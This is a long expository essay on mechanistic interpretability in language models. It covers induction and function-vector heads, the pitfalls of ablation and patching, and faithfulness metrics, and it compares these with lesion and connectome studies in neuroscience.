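where w is the virtual weight, s is the activity of its source, and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. Take two connections from the same token, both with s = 1. One has a weight of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, so its effectiveness is about 0.00045. The other has a weight of only 1 but leads to a token with a probability of 0.2, so its effectiveness is 0.08, nearly 180 times as high. Raising the score of a token that has no chance of coming next makes almost no difference, which is why the model can tolerate the connection to "utions".

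A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so a positive value means the weight helps and a negative value means it harms. This test is more direct, but it takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues applied it mainly to samples.

The share of weights that failed depends on the measure. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to mean much, and the total harm was less than a tenth of the total help. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of all the weights, the loss rose from 3.38 by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights in order of size did much more damage.

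A feature's largest weights sometimes show what it responds to. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest connections led to the tokens that begin Chinese characters, as its name would suggest. The weights with the most effect in the model were also overwhelmingly helpful. But the weights of another feature, which became active at line breaks in computer code, could mislead a researcher. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, so it looked like a feature for position. However, position also reached it through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancelled. Negative weights from other kinds of blank space mattered more, because they kept the feature off everywhere except at line breaks.

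In these cases, the two parts were connected, but the claim about what the connection is for did not hold up. Rats in Vann's experiment similarly did well on memory tasks after losing a substantial connection in Papez's loop, the fibres from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies. But the comparison is limited, because nothing suggests that these fibres are a by-product of limited storage space.

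Removing interference left a model that was still too complex to read, contrary to what Turner and colleagues had hoped. Tens of millions of virtual weights still helped at least slightly, although the original model had fewer than three million parameters. Applying their method in full to large models would also take too much computation. And because a virtual weight is a product of several matrices, removing one does not correspond to any change an engineer could make to the original network.

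### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

The name "induction head" means only that a head matches and copies. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues went further and suggested that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text or prompt without changing its weights.

In small attention-only transformers, induction heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using context. The researchers measured this ability by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. When they removed induction heads from the small models, this measure got worse. Wiring, attention patterns, timing and removal therefore all supported the claim, which is far more evidence than Papez had for emotion.

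By 2024 there was a rival explanation. If a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", certain heads, called function-vector heads, write a compact representation of the task, which here is to find opposites. Researchers can extract this representation, called a function vector, and add it to a model that is reading a prompt with no examples. The model then produces opposites.

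Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The induction score comes from attention. They showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention the head gave, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the earlier copy.
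- The function-vector score comes from an intervention. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task, then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The score is how much this helped the model towards the correct answer.

The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

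### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the models did worse on few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives ten worked examples and then a new question. Performance dropped more than when they removed random heads, which seemed to support Olsson's claim. But some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores, so either property could explain the drop.

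They dealt with this by "ablation with exclusion". They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any that were among the top 2% for function vectors. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise skipped any that were among the top 2% for induction. This is like choosing patients whose damage reaches one structure and spares its neighbour, except that the researchers could decide exactly where the damage went.

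| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrinks with size |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | Large drop, especially in bigger models | The smaller effect |

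Yin and Steinhardt call Olsson's measure the token-loss difference. They calculated it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts.

People had used "in-context learning" for both measures, but the two kinds of head affect them in opposite ways, probably because the measures test different abilities. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so induction heads often improve predictions late in the text by copying. In Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tasks, the correct answer does not appear in the prompt, so induction heads cannot copy it. For example, after "hot, cold", "tall, short" and "early", the model has to produce "late".

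On this evidence, the name "induction head" still describes what the heads do, and they help models use a long context. But the evidence contradicts the claim that they are the main mechanism behind few-shot learning in the larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so part of the disagreement came from generalising from small models to large ones.

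The comparison was not quite even, however, because the induction score measures where a head attends, while the function-vector score already measures whether a head can improve few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which rules out the crudest kind of circularity, but it is still less surprising that removing heads chosen for their effect on such answers makes the answers worse. Excluding the heads that score highly on both measures also means the test cannot show which of their two properties the model relies on.

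### What the timing of training does and does not show

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Someone with only this timeline would probably have credited induction heads with few-shot learning, even though removing them from the finished models made little difference.

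The timing may still not be a coincidence. Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction, a simple mechanism, makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, models might need induction heads to acquire few-shot learning but not need them afterwards. Removing heads from a finished model cannot test this, so the researchers propose removing them during training.

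They also consider the possibility that these heads keep performing induction but take on other functions, which lowers their induction scores. This doesn't easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. But under either explanation, the right name for a head can depend on when in training someone examines it.

### Making the signature stronger

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training a model to have more of them might make it learn better from prompts. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short snippets into the early training text, each containing 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They trained other models on natural text alone, using the same amount of computation.

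In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network but did not make the models reliably better at few-shot tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text did best on simple tasks such as picking the next item in a list, and its induction heads also appeared earlier and in more places. The smaller models are therefore the clearest cases of a stronger signature with no reliable benefit.

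Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the change in few-shot scores, with random heads for comparison:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
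| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained on natural text lost more performance than models trained with snippets when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural training concentrates the work in a few necessary heads, while training with snippets spreads it over heads that can replace one another. The general point that a visible mechanism may not be a necessary one is well supported, but this explanation is less secure. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved the score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones was larger in the model trained with snippets (14.1 points) than in the one trained on natural text (10.4 points).

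These results also seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, since removing induction heads did hurt few-shot learning, but two differences between the studies may explain this. Sabry and Belz removed induction heads even when they also carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered no more than random ones in models above a certain size, and none of Sabry and Belz's models exceeded that size.

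### Later results

The name "induction head" holds up best in tests that require the copying it describes. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to repeat lists in order. This should require copying, because each answer appears in the prompt directly after an earlier copy of the current item. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B moved from each item to the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 of its induction heads lowered that probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing a single induction head had little effect, and the difference from removing random heads became clear only at about ten heads.

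Which kind of head matters more also depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used exclusion to compare an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But in the grown and looped models, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text. The effect of removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing.

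Some heads fit neither label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models learn from examples in a prompt to give answers one higher than the correct sum. It found heads arranged much like an induction circuit, but they pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token, and each head contributes a different piece of that operation. None of them were among the function-vector heads.

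The name "function-vector head" may need correcting, as "memory circuit" did. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the answers in a prompt's examples. Some supported the correct answer, as the name implies, but others, which the paper calls "cancellers", systematically worked against it.

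## When does removing a part mislead?

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" into the sentence about John giving someone a drink, but removing them makes little difference to the answer because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the scores of the right name and the wrong one, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

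A removal test can miss a part that the model normally uses, or make a part look responsible for harm that came from somewhere else.

### Parts that cover for each other

An invented example with two heads shows how backups hide each other's effects. Head A normally adds a = 4 points to the right answer's lead. Head B reads A's output and adds b = 3 − 0.75a points, which is 0 when A is working normally.

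| What the researcher does | A adds | B adds | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Removes A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes A and holds B at its normal output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A seems to contribute 1 point and B nothing when each is removed alone, yet removing both eliminates the whole lead. Removing A while holding B at its normal output reveals that A itself contributes 4 points, because B can no longer react. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell sharply.

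Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless head while the model is intact. Their method therefore measures how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. B's effect grows from 0 to 3, while a useless head's stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths. The method then did no better than chance at finding the backups, so it was not just picking out heads that respond to any damage.

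Researchers already knew about such compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training and so might encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single heads on ordinary training text, but the repair was imperfect and noisy.

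Head B might be a spare that switches on only when A fails, or it might respond to A all the time. Halving A's output would distinguish the two. If B responds all the time, by the formula it would add 1.5 and the lead would be 3.5, whereas a spare would add nothing and the lead would be 2.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a graded test of this kind on four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these core neurons step by step and measured how 81 later parts responded. Of these, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the change, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the core. The researchers call these 52 parts "counterweights" because they already oppose the core's signal in the intact model, and removing the core only releases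 them.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this single mechanism explains self-repair. Their evidence is good for the true-or-false task, but they chose the later parts because those parts had weights linked to words such as "true" and "lie". In the name mover circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. The name "backup" is misleading for those seven because it describes what a head does after damage, while the head's ordinary effect may be to restrain the answer.

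Brains have backups too, but these backups often need time to take over. Bell and Bultitude report that in monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either area causes only a passing deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. This suggested two independent routes. But when experimenters numbed the colliculus and immediately stimulated the frontal eye field, they evoked eye movements only about half the time, and the movements landed erratically.

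*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* describes a test similar to removing both heads. Silencing a frontal area on one side slowed the mice's eye movements towards the opposite side from 0.89 to 1.69 seconds. After about four days of silencing, the difference was no longer significant. Silencing the area on both sides brought the deficit back. A transformer can compensate without this delay because its later layers respond to the removal within the same run.

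### Damage beyond the target

Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex has been removed by suction have trouble when the reward moves from one object to another, react abnormally to a fake snake, and keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, recount that a toxin that spares fibres passing through the area produced only the problem with food.

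To find out which fibres suction might cut, Eldridge and colleagues removed the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three macaques and stained the brains for a marker of fibres that release acetylcholine. The front of the anterior cingulate cortex had less of the marker on the damaged side. The striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from its own cells, showed no difference. They did not test behaviour, so they could not show that losing these fibres causes the problems with emotion and with switching objects. Bell and Bultitude describe more direct evidence from an experiment in which suction of a small strip, aimed at the passing fibres, caused similar problems. Some of the evidence for an emotional role of the orbitofrontal cortex therefore came from damage to fibres that pass through it to other areas.

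Zeroing an attention head has no equivalent effect, because signals from earlier layers still travel along the residual stream. But both brains and networks can malfunction when an intact part loses its usual input.

Aggleton and colleagues reported in 2010 that lesions of the anterior thalamic nuclei almost eliminate the activity of two genes in the upper layers of the retrosplenial cortex, although the neurons there look intact. A rat with such a lesion may forget partly because its retrosplenial cortex has stopped working properly.

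Zebra finches provide a clearer case. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, and silencing Nif disrupts the song. But after permanent damage to Nif, the song recovers within a day or two, as activity in HVC returns to normal. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the loss of Nif disrupted the song only through its effect on HVC.

A head's average output can work like that input from Nif. Later layers were trained with it present, so zeroing the head may put them in a state that never occurs in normal use. HVC recovered by adjusting to the loss, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem because it replaces the head's output with its average instead of zero.

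Researchers can also estimate how much harm any disturbance would do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, compares an ablation with other disturbances of the same size in the same place. If zeroing a part lowered accuracy by 12 points and a random disturbance of equal size lowered it by 10, little of the harm would be specific to what the part computes.

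Control lesions serve a similar purpose in animals. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, removed the primary visual cortex of some mice and the touch area of others. Removing the touch area affected vision much less, so surgery alone could not explain the deficit in the first group. But such a control cannot correct for an inaccurate lesion. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that silencing tissue beyond the target can exaggerate a deficit, and that leaving some of the target active can hide one.

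Ablating a whole attention head changes the input to every later component. A more precise test removes one connection, which changes the input to a single chosen component and leaves the parts at both ends intact. The experimenters who infused a drug where thalamic fibres end in the rat's hippocampal formation did much the same thing.

### What goes in place of the missing part

Setting a head or neuron to zero does not always remove its information. Ahmad and colleagues compare a neuron's activation on a statement with its activation on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. If m is the midpoint of the two and Δ is the second minus the first, replacing the neuron's activation with v gives a "dose" of

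λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives it the value it would have on the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, so m = 3. On the true statement, Δ = −4 and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement would. On the false statement, Δ = 4 and the dose is +1.5, so removing the neuron strengthens its signal.

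Replacing the activation with an overall average of 3 would give a dose of 0 here. But for another pair of statements, with activations of 6 and 4, the same average would give the true statement a dose of −2. Resampling replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another input, so the dose depends on which input is chosen.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect the evaluation of a whole circuit. They used the name mover circuit, which its discoverers had tested by keeping it intact and replacing the outputs of the model's other heads with averages. The score is the right name's remaining lead as a percentage of its lead in the full model. The circuit scored 87% in the original test.

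| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections outside the circuit instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use resampled outputs instead of averages | Lower |
| Make replacements at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

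The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between real prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average but match it poorly on many individual prompts.

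No replacement value is right for every purpose. Researchers showed this with a tiny transformer whose workings they knew, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Setting that connection to zero breaks the calculation, but resampling its value from another text changes nothing, because the two values are identical. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

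### What the chosen task can hide or create

Rats with a cut mammillothalamic tract passed the first stage of Vann's maze test, where scent could guide them. The fornix seems even less important in some tasks. Aggleton and colleagues describe a problem in which black with white and stripes with grey earn a reward, but black with grey and stripes with white do not. A rat has to learn the combinations, because no single pattern predicts the reward. Fornix lesions usually have no effect on such problems and sometimes improve learning, although they impair many spatial tasks.

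Testing only one task can also make general damage look specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and mix of components, a result after which many studies would have stopped testing.

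Li and Subramani then removed the circuits for the other tasks. With one method, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which evidently matter for almost everything the models do. A comparison with random sets could not have revealed this, because they mostly leave out such blocks.

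Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks but less consistent from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani's results are a strong argument for testing other tasks, but they don't rule out task-specific circuits of heads and blocks, since the methods for finding circuits may be at fault. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

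A double dissociation is better evidence of a specific role than a single dissociation. Suppose removing part A cuts a model's accuracy on capitals from 90% to 40% but leaves its accuracy on arithmetic at 90%. Naming capitals might be easier to disrupt than arithmetic. But if removing part B harms arithmetic and does not affect accuracy on capitals, that explanation cannot account for both results.

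The exclusion control for induction heads produced a similar pattern in the larger models. Phillips and LeDoux's experiment on fear did not, because damage to the amygdala reduced both fear responses they tested.

### Necessary without doing the job

Removing a radio's power supply silences it, even though that part does not select the station. Quintana and colleagues call a brain area "permissive" if other areas need its input to work but it does not provide information for the task, and "instructive" if it does provide such information. Nif seems to be permissive for song, at least in adult birds that have already learned it.

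Quintana and colleagues tested the role of the visual cortex in detecting faint patterns by silencing it with light in mice. They first silenced it on a third of trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials. They then silenced it throughout each session, and the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. When they went back to silencing a third of trials, the deficit returned.

If the visual cortex were only permissive, the areas that depended on it should have adjusted during the second stage and coped with the third. The researchers therefore concluded that mice normally use information from the visual cortex but can switch to another route. This is plausible, though the light reduced firing in the visual cortex by only about three-quarters, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice recover.

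This method relies on the brain's ability to adapt, so it would not work on a network with fixed weights. Activation patching is another way to find out what a part contributes. It replaces the part's activation with its activation on a different, deliberately chosen input. If a head carries the name "Mary", replacing its output with its output on a sentence about Susan should move the answer towards "Susan". A head that only supplies a constant would have the same output on both sentences, so the swap would change nothing.

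### Putting the part back

Patching can also restore a part. A researcher gives the model a sentence with the wrong names and inserts one head's activation from the original sentence. If the original answer returns, the head's information is enough to produce it in that setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between ablation and steering. Ablation suggests that the removed part is necessary, while steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and suggests that the direction is sufficient. But steering may bypass the steps that normally produce that direction.

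Patching can mislead in a related way. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an altered activation can produce the expected answer through a "hidden pathway" that the model never uses in normal operation. Checking for unusual activations does not solve the problem, because some unusual changes are harmless.

Patching and ablation may also give different results because they are different operations. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that patching changes one run of the model, while editing the weights changes every run.

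Researchers often test a circuit for both sufficiency and necessity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside the circuit with averages and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers then replace the circuit itself and repeat the calculation on the rest of the model, which should score 0.

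The invented heads A and B show why both tests are needed. If nothing else in the model matters, A alone gives the full lead of 4, so it scores 4/4 = 1. But removing A leaves a lead of 3, so the second score is 0.75 instead of 0. A is sufficient for the answer, but a circuit that contains only A is incomplete. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding the heads their method had found.

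The Papez circuit experiment that comes closest to restoring a part used pulses of light in the anterior thalamic nuclei of rats with a cut mammillothalamic tract. The pulses improved the rats' memory, even though they came at a steady rate and carried no information about which arms of the maze a rat had visited. The tract may therefore be partly permissive, keeping the thalamic neurons active enough to use information that reaches them by other routes.

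## How much can wiring establish, and what should a name claim before removal tests?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much wiring reveals about function. The review *Connectomes* describes views that range from wiring as a weak constraint on function to wiring as the right starting point for simulating a brain. Papez's mistake might suggest that wiring reveals almost nothing, while the heads that turn countries into capitals suggest that someone with an exact wiring diagram could read off what each part does. Papez's case cannot settle the question, because he knew only part of the anatomy. But biologists have since produced connectomes, maps of nearly every connection in a nervous system, for a few small animals.

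### Simulating a fly's brain

The connectome of the fruit fly's central brain covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same rule:

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20

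Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level in millivolts, t is time in milliseconds, and g is the neuron's input. When a neuron fires, g in each of its targets rises by 0.275 for every synapse between them, or drops by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. The change fades over about 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when v reaches 7. One spike through 100 synapses raises v by at most about 4.3, so the target does not fire, but two spikes in quick succession can make it fire.

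The value 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. The researchers took the other constants from earlier work on flies and used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to judge whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed, fire in every run with the real connection strengths. MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled.

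For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies' behaviour with the simulation:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but predicting "no extension" every time would have been correct for 92 (87%). The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 types it picked out had the predicted effect, compared with 14 of the 106 types overall. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding this screen.

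The simulation also helped correct a label. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons helped attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding movements, but not strongly enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

In another case, the full wiring diagram was a better guide than the direct connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger grooming. One group makes 103 synapses with it and the other makes 78. The simulation predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. From the direct connections alone, an anatomist would probably have expected both groups to activate it. But the group with 78 also excites three neurons that seem to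 inhibit aBN1. Silencing these three in the simulation let the group activate aBN1, though nobody had tested this in flies.

Wiring can therefore reveal a good deal about function. But in building the fly model, Shiu and colleagues had advantages that Papez lacked. They chose short routes from sense organs to movements, and they already knew the inputs and outputs.

The model also missed the roles of two neuron types. One is Phantom, an inhibitory type that starts feeding movements in real flies. It may have been missed because the model's neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else is driving it. The other is Usnea, which probably communicates through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

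### What a complete map leaves open

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how excitable each neuron is or how quickly it responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how much these missing details matter. They built a model of 64 neuron types in the fly's visual system, using the real connections and 734 unknown parameters, then trained it to detect motion in videos.

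The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points. Together, they correctly predicted whether each of 32 well-studied neuron types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The models also predicted which neurons respond to movement in particular directions. With the same wiring but random values for the other parameters, the predictions about brightness were still accurate, but those about direction were poor. Some properties of these neurons therefore follow largely from the wiring, while others depend on details that the map does not include.

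Lappalainen and colleagues filled in these details by assuming that the circuit detects motion. They had good reason to, since physiologists had studied motion detection in these neurons for years. Papez also assumed a function when he interpreted his anatomy, but he had no comparable evidence for it.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran describes training one artificial network to copy another with the same connections but different cell properties. Even identical connections were often not enough to determine how the network's activity would unfold.

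The missing details can also change whether a wiring pattern seems to matter. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns about smells, and compared the real wiring with versions in which the cells' output connections were shuffled. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher on a memory test when Liu tuned the unmeasured properties freely, even separately for each version, but 9 points lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with recordings from flies.

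The result depended mainly on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Liu took the likely share, about 44%, from published imaging, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Flies can learn, so the fault must be in the model. Other claims held in every version of the test, including that separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment help the model learn.

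### Signals outside the wires

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 188 neurons in its head, and biologists have had a map of its synapses since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated these neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

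Wiring had some predictive value, since directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But the researchers found reliable evidence that many connected pairs had no effect on each other under these conditions. When they simulated the responses from the wiring, using synapse counts for connection strengths and gene expression for signs, the fit was worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

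Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemical signals, including neuropeptides, which drift between neurons. They found 53 pairs in which one neuron affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs are good candidates for communication that does not travel through synapses.

A later model from the same laboratory complicates what looked like strong evidence against reading function from anatomy. The model, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, could use only the worm's real connections but learned their strengths from the recordings. For worms left out of the fitting, it predicted responses 92% as well as those responses predicted one another. Models with shuffled connections did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not improve the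 predictions.

The two findings are compatible. The wiring limits where signals can go, but the researchers had to measure the worm's responses to learn how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. The later model may also represent some chemical signals as signals passing through several neurons. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that chemical signalling may be very important for particular connections even if it accounts for little of the total.

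Naming worm neurons by their prominence in the wiring diagram would be risky. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the best-connected group of neurons in the anatomy with the best-connected group in the signalling measurements. Only one left–right pair, AVEL and AVER, belonged to both. The signalling measurements would have given little support for calling the other anatomical hubs "control centres".

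### The Donkey Kong transistor

Engineers understand computer chips at every level, so researchers can test neuroscience's methods on a chip and check whether they lead to the right explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Their complete diagram of its 3,510 transistors was accurate enough to simulate the chip perfectly as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

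A statistical analysis of the connections sorted the transistors into several "types" that reflected real patterns in the layout, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The analysis did not come close to explaining how the processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

Jonas and Kording then removed the transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might have called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

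The name would be absurd, because these transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, and Donkey Kong happened to need them. But it would have passed a removal test with two control tasks. The experimenters could also remove exactly one transistor without damaging its neighbours. Their mistake would have been to infer what the part is for from results on three games.

Jonas and Kording's study is weaker evidence against inferring function from wiring than against careless naming. An engineer who knows what a transistor does can work out from a few connections that a group of them adds two digits. The study tested general-purpose statistical methods, not this kind of inference. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation rather than running a whole game.

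### Transformers built to be read

Most transformers have too many connections for researchers to trace them as an engineer traces a circuit diagram. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with few connections. They forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

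The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening mark and another indicates which kind it is. Attention head 82 in layer 10 then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 in total, including those outside the circuit, which Gao and colleagues thought was few enough that someone might understand the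 components without knowing the task in advance.

The researchers found that keeping only a circuit preserved performance on its task, while removing only that circuit severely damaged performance. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes that the whole model would make. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two opening brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. As predicted, the whole model failed on long lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also fool it. These successful predictions are better evidence than a good score on the original task, because the researchers derived them from the mechanism.

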